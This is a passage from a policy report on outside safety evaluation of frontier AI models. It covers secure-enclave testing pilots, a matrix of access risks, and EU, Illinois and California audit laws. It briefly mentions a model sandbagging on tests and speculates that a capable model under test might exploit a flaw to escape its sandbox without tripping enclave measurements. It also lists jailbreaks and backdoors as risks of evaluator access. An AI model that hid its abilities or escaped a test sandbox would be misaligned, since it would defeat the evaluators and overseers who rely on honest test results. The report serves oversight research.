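The sixth step is difficult because the code can itself contain trade secrets. OpenMined, the non-profit that develops the PySyft software for managing these tests, lets each side black out parts of its code. A program then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data over a network. The evaluator can't see how the developer's hidden code works but knows that the code can't pass on the questions.

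### What each side must still trust

Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer. If the secret numbers leaked, someone could forge an attestation. Outsiders also can't inspect the lowest layers of the chip's software. Trask and colleagues reply that these layers are the same for every customer, which makes it hard for a cloud company to tamper with them to harm one user. They think an enclave is safe as long as the cloud company and the manufacturer have too little to gain from colluding.

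The evaluator also relies on the developer to load the right model, and on the approved software to have no flaw that would leak the questions. The developer relies on its own review of the evaluator's code to keep its secrets out of the results.

In Google's 2026 pilot, the evaluators had to trust parts of the system they could not check themselves. Google found it too hard to rebuild Gemini's software entirely from public parts, so the evaluators could not inspect all of it. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and outsiders could not fully reproduce the operating system to check it. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that ran one of the tests, knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement.

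Google therefore built the model, owned the cloud and vouched for the enclave. An enclave normally protects its users from a dishonest cloud company, but here the cloud company was also the developer of the model being tested. The pilot protected well against questions accidentally leaking into training data, which is probably the more common problem, but less well against deliberate cheating. A future test could use a cloud that neither side owns, and the evaluator could verify the attestation for itself.

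### From GPT-2 to Gemini

AISI and Anthropic took part in an earlier pilot in 2024, which Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Claude and a public biology dataset in place of AISI's questions, so neither organisation used its own secrets.

| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
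| Evaluators | AISI | AVERI; Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
| Model | GPT-2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Questions | Five rows of the CAMEL-bio dataset | Unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark; Singapore's private prompts about locally harmful content |
| Hardware | NVIDIA H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud | One NVIDIA H100 enclave on Google's cloud |
| Reported outcome | The test ran, taking 28 minutes 3 seconds in all | The tests ran; the technical report gives no safety scores |

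The 2026 pilot, announced in August, was an advance because two organisations put their actual secrets into one machine. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that the 2024 pilot had not done this. OpenMined has an interest in the result and lists Google among PySyft's early funders.

However, "frontier-class" is a generous description of Flash Lite, which was the cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family and already on sale. The pilot therefore did not show whether a developer would put an unreleased flagship model into an enclave.

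It also left open whether a flagship model would fit in the enclave. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters, about one seven-hundredth as many as the trillion-parameter model used as an example for CAISI+. Google doesn't publish Flash Lite's size, but one H100 has 80 GB of memory. If all of Flash Lite's weights were in that memory at one byte each, it had fewer than 80 billion parameters. A trillion-parameter model would need more than 12 such chips for its weights alone, and the enclave would have to protect the data that passes between them.

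*Attestable Audits* (2025), which describes a prototype built on Amazon's enclaves, reported that a lack of multi-GPU support limited the size of the models such systems could test. Trask and colleagues say they plan to explore clusters of many H100 GPUs or newer B200s next.

Speed is a smaller obstacle, since an enclave slows the GPU by less than 5%. In 2024, moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute 11 seconds. Writing and approving the job took about 27 minutes more, even with everyone on the same call. In 2026, legal agreements and code review still held up the work.

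### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

An enclave is only one way to protect a model from the people testing it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists the main dangers and matches them with controls. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published the paper in May 2026. It draws on 39 experts from developers, testing organisations, government and cybersecurity, and on three online workshops held between October and December 2025.

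Google supported the project, though the paper says that its views aren't necessarily Google's. Google has a stake in the subject because it decides how much access outsiders get to Gemini. The paper doesn't define "sufficient access", which developers and evaluators are most likely to disagree about.

The paper's Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to seven security risks and one possible outcome, weaponisation. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps but isn't the main route, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. This table compares three types of access, with a dash where the matrix gives no rating.

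| Risk | Sending queries | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft, by copying the weights or training an imitation on the model's answers | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction: learning enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model | Low | Medium | – |
| Model manipulation, such as adding a backdoor | – | – | High |
| Jailbreak or other safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
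| Weaponisation: using the model to do real harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure of sensitive information | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise: theft of an evaluator's login | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence: access that continues after the test | Medium | – | High |

Being able to change a model's internals is the most dangerous type of access in the matrix. Even queries carry some risk, because someone who collects enough answers can use them to train a copy of the model.

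The ratings are expert opinion, which the paper calls indicative, and many of its examples don't involve outside testing. One of the closest is from 2023, when Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. But Meta had given out copies of the model, which a developer-run workspace is designed to avoid.

The matrix can't show how much a workspace helps, because "reading internals" covers both reading the weights and reading activations, the temporary signals inside a model as it produces an answer. An evaluator who studies activations with the developer's tools could steal much less than one who can read the weights. Red teams are hired to find jailbreaks, and any customer can look for them too, so the "high" rating for jailbreaks through queries needs careful reading. An evaluator adds to the risk mainly by keeping records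 of jailbreaks that work, or by using versions without filters.

### Who is responsible for the controls

Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for every technical control, including enclaves for access to weights, separate environments for fine-tuning, and logins that expire automatically. The developer and evaluator share responsibility for all the contractual controls and most of the procedures, such as screening staff, deleting data after a test and reporting security breaches. The paper assigns no control to the evaluator alone, even though a careless evaluator could lose a password or a file of working jailbreaks. A contract should name the person at each organisation responsible for each shared duty, because otherwise each organisation may assume the other is handling it.

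Some of the controls also conflict with keeping the test questions secret. The paper recommends that both sides log and review test sessions to prevent theft, and that the developer review patterns in the queries to stop an evaluator from reconstructing the model's abilities. A developer that did either thoroughly would learn a great deal about the test. In an enclave, the developer can't read the queries, so it can't notice an evaluator who is collecting answers to train a copy of the model.

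The two sides could reduce the conflict by writing limits into the approved code, such as caps on the number of queries and the length of each answer. The enclave would enforce the limits without showing the developer any questions. The evaluator would have to estimate in advance how many queries it needed, which is easy for a fixed benchmark but hard for a red team.

### Work that nobody can plan in advance

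Evaluators often decide what to try next after seeing the last result, but in an enclave any new code needs both sides' approval. At 28 minutes per job, as in the 2024 pilot, a team could run about 17 jobs in an eight-hour day, and only if the developer's reviewers were available all day.

Red teams that work only with prompts could avoid most of this delay. Both sides could approve a simple chat program once, and the evaluators could then send any prompt without further approval, because prompts are data. But they would have to see each answer before writing the next prompt, so text would leave the enclave throughout the test. Research on a model's internals would be harder, since testing a new idea usually requires new code, which both sides would have to approve.

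Agents are also difficult to test in an enclave. On a cyber range, a model has to communicate with many simulated computers, but an enclave's software blocks or tightly limits outgoing messages. The testers would have to move the range inside the enclave or approve a connection to it. Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves might make cyber tests safer, because a model that altered its own sandbox would change the software's hash and the test would stop. This may not stop every attack, because the chip takes its measurements as the software loads, and a capable model might exploit a flaw in a running program without changing the measured files.

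### Secrets in the results

An enclave can't protect a secret if the agreed results contain it. But a limit on the size of released files would make stealing the model's weights very slow. If each approved job could release 10 megabytes, an evaluator would need 210,000 jobs to extract a trillion-parameter model of 2.1 TB.

Some secrets are short enough to fit in a single line. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, notes that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators can work out details of a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to its next tokens. These probabilities are part of AL2 access, and withholding them makes the evaluation less precise.

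The two sides also have to agree on who receives the results and who may publish them. In the 2026 pilot, the model's answers left the enclave, and AVERI's staff decrypted and judged them. This helped AVERI because people could check the judgements. A developer with a more secret model might agree to release only a total score. The evaluator could then not tell whether a low score came from a safe model or from a mistake in the evaluator's scoring code.

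Information can also leak through side channels, such as how long a computation takes or how often chips exchange data. An observer who can't read the encrypted traffic between GPUs may still learn something about a model's design from the timing of that traffic. After the 2024 pilot, Trask and colleagues said this problem should be solved before anyone uses large clusters. The risk is greatest for the frontier models that most need testing, because they need the most GPUs.

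### Is it the model that customers get?

An attestation identifies the software in the enclave, but it doesn't show that customers get the same model, because theirs runs on the developer's ordinary servers. A dishonest developer could submit a version specially trained to be safer, and even an honest one could update the product a week after the test.

The developer could publish a hash of the weights before the test, which would at least stop it from claiming afterwards that it had tested a different model. To prove that customers get the same model, the developer would also need attestations from its public servers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes hardware that could verify that a test ran on the relevant model without revealing the model's details, but it is still only a proposal.

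Evaluators can already make a rougher check by sending the enclave and the public product the same few hundred prompts, chosen from those that needn't stay secret, and comparing the answers. A large difference would justify asking questions but wouldn't prove cheating, because the product may have filters, standing instructions and tools that the bare model lacks.

Testing the whole product would avoid that difference. But Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary for more reasons as testing moves from a model to a full system, and then to several agents.

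### The developer can still say no

Whichever side rents the enclave can turn it off. Even if the evaluator rents it, the developer decides whether to send a model and has to agree again before anyone can repeat the test.

An enclave would not have prevented AISI's loss of access to Mythos 5.1. It would have protected Anthropic's weights, but it would not have removed the American government's request to hold new models back. According to The Indian Express, AISI said in a letter published in September 2026 that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. NPR describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess.

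A contract could help a little by guaranteeing access to the tested version for a fixed period, for example until a year after the model's release. Other evaluators could then repeat a disputed test on that version, even if the developer had replaced it in its products.

### Is black-box access enough?

In 2024 Stephen Casper and others argued that evaluators who can only send prompts and read answers can't audit a model rigorously. Hurel and colleagues summarise their reasons. Evaluators can try only a limited number of prompts, and their assumptions affect which ones they choose. They may also misunderstand why a prompt produced a particular answer, because they don't know how the developer designed the model. Casper and his co-authors wanted evaluators to have access to the model's internals and to information about its training and safety controls.

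Later research supports part of this argument. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which red-teaming was more effective with access to a model's internal state than with prompts alone.

Deeper access, such as to a model's activations, is most valuable when a developer wants to release a model because outsiders found no dangerous ability. If a model completes all 32 steps of an attack on AISI's range, evaluators don't need to see its activations to conclude that it can. If it fails, they can't be sure whether it lacks the ability, is holding back or needed a better prompt.

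The case for restricting access is that a developer can't recall weights once a foreign state has copied them, whereas a mistaken evaluation can be repeated. Each additional evaluator also gives an attacker more staff, laptops and passwords to target.

The risk of losing the weights is a good reason not to send out copies, but a weaker reason to limit evaluators to prompts. In a workspace on the developer's servers, evaluators can read activations or fine-tune a model without being able to download it. The developer can record what they do and delete the altered copy afterwards. A fine-tuned model may still be dangerous while it exists, but that risk is much smaller than the risk of losing the weights.

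There was no known outside white-box test of a closed model at the start of 2026, which suggests that developers have been slow to use existing protections. Charnock and colleagues think enclaves and similar tools must become more efficient for large computations and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale. A workspace needs only staff time and the developer's willingness to let outsiders in, not a new kind of chip.

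For now, a workspace is better for investigating a frontier model, and an enclave is better for running a fixed set of secret questions on a smaller one. NIST's new platform would be a sensible place to try enclaves next. The platform's questions are already secret and are reused for many models, and a developer that won't send its weights to NIST might agree to put them in an enclave.

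## Laws that require outside evaluation: the EU, Illinois and California

When outside testing is voluntary, a developer can withhold its models, as AISI found when Anthropic did not send it Mythos 5.1. The European Union, Illinois and California have passed laws on outside evaluation. The EU expects outsiders to test the most capable models. Illinois will require large developers to hire outsiders to audit them every year. California has written rules for AI auditors but does not require any frontier developer to hire one.

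### What the EU asks of developers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, but does not require them to use an outside evaluator.

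The duty to use outsiders comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A developer that signs the Code can use it to show that it is complying with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. There are two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through a full assessment.
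- The developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Under the second exception, a developer can release a model without outside tests and still follow the Code if the few qualified evaluators are all busy at other companies.

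Signatories also agree to give some independent evaluators free access after a model's release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. This access helps evaluators who were not chosen for the earlier tests, but it comes too late to influence the release.

Signing is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused. A company that has not signed must still comply with the Act, but it can propose its own way of doing so, which might not include outside testers.

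### How much access is "appropriate"?

The Code calls for evaluators to have enough access, information, time and other resources to do their work. It gives a figure for time, 20 business days, but is much vaguer about access to the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that "appropriate" can mean current "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, and that the Code does not specify when developers must use each. They match each phrase with one of their access levels and suggest when it might be suitable.

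| Phrase in the Code | Access level | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| "Best practice" | AL1 (black-box) | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| "The state of the art" | AL2 (grey-box) | A significant jump in capabilities |
| "More innovative" | AL3 (white-box) | A step change in capabilities, a release that depends on the test results, or a case where privacy tools can protect the model's internals |

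This is the researchers' interpretation of the Code and is not binding. A developer with a far more capable model could still only let evaluators send prompts and read the answers, and call that best practice. The term "best practice" is also partly circular, since it depends on what developers already do. If none of them let outsiders study a closed model's internals, each can say it does as much as the others.

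AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that Charnock and colleagues discuss, instead requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This is better because it ties access to what the testers are trying to find out. A team checking whether a model is sandbagging could argue that it needs to see the model's internal activity. But the standard does not list which methods each question requires, so the developer and the evaluator can still disagree about what access is sufficient.

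Some disagreements will be more about staff time than secrecy. Developers need people to set up accounts, supervise visits and protect documents, and the staff who know how may be busy preparing the release. Charnock and colleagues suggest that each developer appoint one person to coordinate an evaluation, and that both sides use standard terms to shorten negotiations.

### The Commission's power to test a model itself

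Article 92 of the AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model when the information it has obtained from the developer is not enough to judge whether the company is complying with the Act. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. In either case, it must first consult the European AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states.

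The Commission can appoint independent experts, from the panel or elsewhere, to do the testing. It can request access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Act does not mention weights or activations here, but the wording seems broad enough to cover AL3 access. A developer could still argue that a particular test doesn't need that access.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer that refuses access. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it. AISI has no comparable powers. But the Commission's power to fine is only months old, so developers have little basis for predicting how much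 access it would insist on.

The Commission's power is weaker before a model is released. The Act mainly concerns models that companies place on the EU market, so a developer has a better argument for refusing to hand over a model it uses only internally. Such models can also be dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. An American request to withhold a model could still hinder access, as it did in Britain, though the EU's larger market and its fines would make refusing the Commission more expensive.

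### Who would do the testing for the EU

The AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but testing models is a small part of its work. It also writes guidance, supervises compliance with the other rules on general-purpose AI, and supports European research and industry.

The scientific panel, which can have up to 60 members, advises the AI Office and can alert it to a dangerous model. Its members must be independent of AI developers, as must any expert the Commission appoints to test a model. This requirement would make it hard to appoint a contractor such as Irregular, whose income comes from the companies it would be testing.

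In 2025 the Commission also invited bids for six contracts, worth about €9 million in total, for technical help with AI safety. Five covered types of risk, including biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control, and the sixth was for software to test agents. The total is roughly an eighth of AISI's budget for one year. It could pay for useful tests and specialist advice, but not for a permanent institute with its own ranges and a large technical staff.

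### Europe's test sites for farms, hospitals, factories and cities

The EU has shared sites for testing AI, called Testing and Experimentation Facilities. They are grouped into four networks, one each for farming and food, healthcare, manufacturing, and cities. The Commission and national governments committed more than €220 million to them for five years from 2023. That is about €11 million a year for each network, split among sites in several countries.

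These facilities let companies try nearly finished products in realistic conditions. The maker of a weeding robot can run it in a field, and a company that makes X-ray analysis software can test it with a hospital. The facilities are meant mainly for smaller firms, since few of them have their own test sites.

They are poorly suited to testing whether a frontier model can help someone make a pathogen or take over a corporate network. Such tests need models with reduced safeguards, isolated computers and people who know how attacks work. A hospital site offers clinicians and medical equipment. It could test a medical product built on Gemini, for example, and find errors that a general laboratory would miss. But it would need a new security system to hold Gemini's weights and different staff to judge dangerous answers.

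### Illinois: an annual audit of the company's promises

Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. California and New York had already imposed safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, but Illinois went further by requiring an independent audit each year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the duty to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's. Audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

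The auditor checks the company's conduct and does not have to test a model. From 2028 each large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased weights and uses third parties to assess its models. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.

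A company could therefore pass by making modest promises and keeping them. If its framework committed it to one week of outside testing, the auditor could confirm that the week happened without judging whether it was long enough. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own criteria, not just check the methods a company has chosen. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change. Illinois requires only one audit a year, though large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months.

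The developer chooses and pays its auditor without needing the state's approval. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier model safety. Payment can't depend on the result, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest". A shareholding would presumably count, but it is less clear whether a joint business group, such as Accenture's with Anthropic, would.

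The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and forbid copying. These rules give the auditor a strong claim to internal test reports but do not mention running or fine-tuning a model, so it would be difficult to derive a right to AL2 or AL3 access from them.

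The Act also protects certain safety employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the state, a federal authority or a manager, but it does not mention reports to the auditor. Other laws may protect an employee who goes to the auditor, but after the dismissals at OpenAI, an explicit protection in the Act would have been useful.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. The Act does not give the agency or the attorney general a right to the unredacted report, so they could have trouble finding out whether a developer had used redactions to hide a serious failure.

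A developer that fails to have an audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the first penalty would be at most 0.005% of a year's revenue. Embarrassment and the risk of losing customers are likely to matter more than the penalty.

### California: rules for auditors without a duty to hire them

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organization" for auditors with proven expertise in judging AI risks. By January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must decide how organisations apply, what standards they must meet and when it can suspend them. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires applicants to submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, which lets the state reject a weak tester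 before it starts work.

A designated organisation may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the payment terms may not depend on the result. The company must not control the organisation. The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know what testers would need to see, but their employers have an interest in keeping the standards easy to meet.

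Under the same text, no developer has to engage one of these organisations or undergo an audit. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". The bill gives the organisations no right of access to any model, so a developer can refuse them just as it can refuse AISI.

An earlier draft of the bill would have encouraged developers to take part by having courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, unless the person suing could prove otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Legislators dropped this provision and later a planned state commission on AI standards. The Senate passed a January version by 31 votes to 7 and accepted the final one by 39 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA SB813*, 2026).

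Dropping the presumption was probably right, though it weakened the incentive to hire an auditor. No one yet knows how well an audit predicts whether a frontier model will cause harm, and the presumption would have made an injured person rebut a certificate that the developer had paid for. Under the enacted law, an audit done to a recognised standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case, so careful developers may still want one.

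The other law, AB 1405, regulates a wider group of auditors. Its main rule, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), is that from January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state and paying an annual fee. A covered audit examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. To register, auditors must supply information about their services, qualifications and procedures. Registration isn't an examination, and the state must tell the public that it does not endorse the auditors on the list.

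Registered auditors may not review their own work or have interests that would compromise their independence. They also can't assign anyone to an audit who had an important role in its subject matter at the company during the previous 12 months. The rule for auditors who want to join the company is weaker. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are working on the audit, whereas an early draft would have banned them from taking one for 12 months afterward.

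The most useful provision of AB 1405 concerns access. Auditors' reports must describe any material gaps in the evidence, systems or access they had, though the law does not entitle auditors to see anything in particular. The report goes to the company, which does not have to publish it. If the law also included a duty to publish like the one in Illinois, outsiders could see when a reassuring result rested on very little access.

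| | EU Code of Practice | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders do | Test models for systemic risks | Audit the company's compliance each year | Assess AI risks if a developer hires them | Audit controls needed to comply with state law |
| Is it compulsory for frontier developers? | For signatories, with two exceptions | Yes, for large developers from 2028 | No | No, but auditors must register from 2029 |
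| Who approves the outsiders | The developer, using the Code's criteria | The developer, using the Act's criteria | A state agency | A state agency registers them without endorsing them |
| Who pays them | Usually the developer; the Code sets no fee | The developer | Usually the company assessed | Usually the company audited |
| Access secured | "Appropriate" access to the model | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | None | None, but the report must state gaps |

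Illinois has made audits mandatory but has no system for approving auditors. California has created such a system without requiring audits, and its criteria are due by the day the Illinois audits begin. A developer could therefore hire a California-designated organisation for its Illinois audit as evidence that the auditor was competent. But if California publishes its criteria at the last moment, no organisation will have been designated when the first companies start looking for an auditor.

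### The White House Accord's auditors

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also provides for external auditors, but it is voluntary, so a company that dismissed its auditor would break a public promise but not the law. The accord seems to have had some effect, since OpenAI counts its embedded assessments towards meeting it.

The accord probably can't replace an Illinois audit. Illinois will let developers comply by following an equivalent federal law, regulation or guidance document, but only if it requires independent audits of their risk assessments and incident reporting. The accord is voluntary, so it may not meet that condition. If Congress made the accord's audits compulsory, with standards at least as strict as Illinois's, the state could accept them and developers would avoid two overlapping audits.

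### Does a legal duty solve the access problem?

A law can require developers to accept outside evaluation, whereas the main weakness of AISI's agreements is that developers can refuse. A law can also protect an auditor from losing all access after a critical report. Illinois's law only partly protects auditors, because a developer must hire one every year but can choose a different one the next time.

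Evaluators need expertise and agreed tests as well as access, and a legal duty to evaluate doesn't create experts or tests. The EU allows for the lack of experts by making an exception for developers that can't find evaluators. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for company accounts but hardly yet for frontier AI safety. Government institutes got different scores for the same model even in school mathematics, so two competent auditors could easily disagree about something as hard to measure as the risk of losing control of a model.

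Auditors can read documents in the developer's offices, but tests based on nuclear secrets need secure premises with classified computers, and none of these laws provides those either.

Supporters of a legal duty can reply that it creates the demand that pays for the missing experts. If every large developer must buy an audit each year, people will train as auditors and investors will back new firms. There is a precedent in financial auditing, which grew into a very large business after US federal law began in the 1930s to require independent audits of companies that sold securities to the public.

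The same history shows that the quality of audits can take a long time to catch up with demand. Congress did not set up an independent body to inspect the auditors of listed companies until 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor had also earned millions of dollars from consulting for it. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" and an accreditation scheme for frontier AI. They worry that if auditing grows without such checks, it will become box-ticking.

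The demand may also be too small to pay for everything that is missing. Suppose six large developers each hired five auditors for ten weeks a year, and each auditor worked 40 weeks:

6 developers × 5 auditors × 10 weeks ÷ 40 working weeks = 7.5 full-time auditors

That is about $2.6 million a year at the Institute for Progress's estimate of $350,000 per technical post. It would support one or two small specialist firms, whereas CAISI+ would cost at least $67 million a year to run. Real audits might need more people, and an audit firm would add its profit, but even ten times that amount would not pay for a high-security facility.

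The reply is therefore convincing for auditors who read records and interview staff, but much less so for testing sites and tests of dangerous capabilities, which need a separate source of money. Illinois already requires large developers to share the cost of administering its Act. A legislature could extend this kind of fee to pay for testers and a secure site, much as American nuclear plants pay for their inspectors. Developers would then fund the tests without choosing who carried them out.
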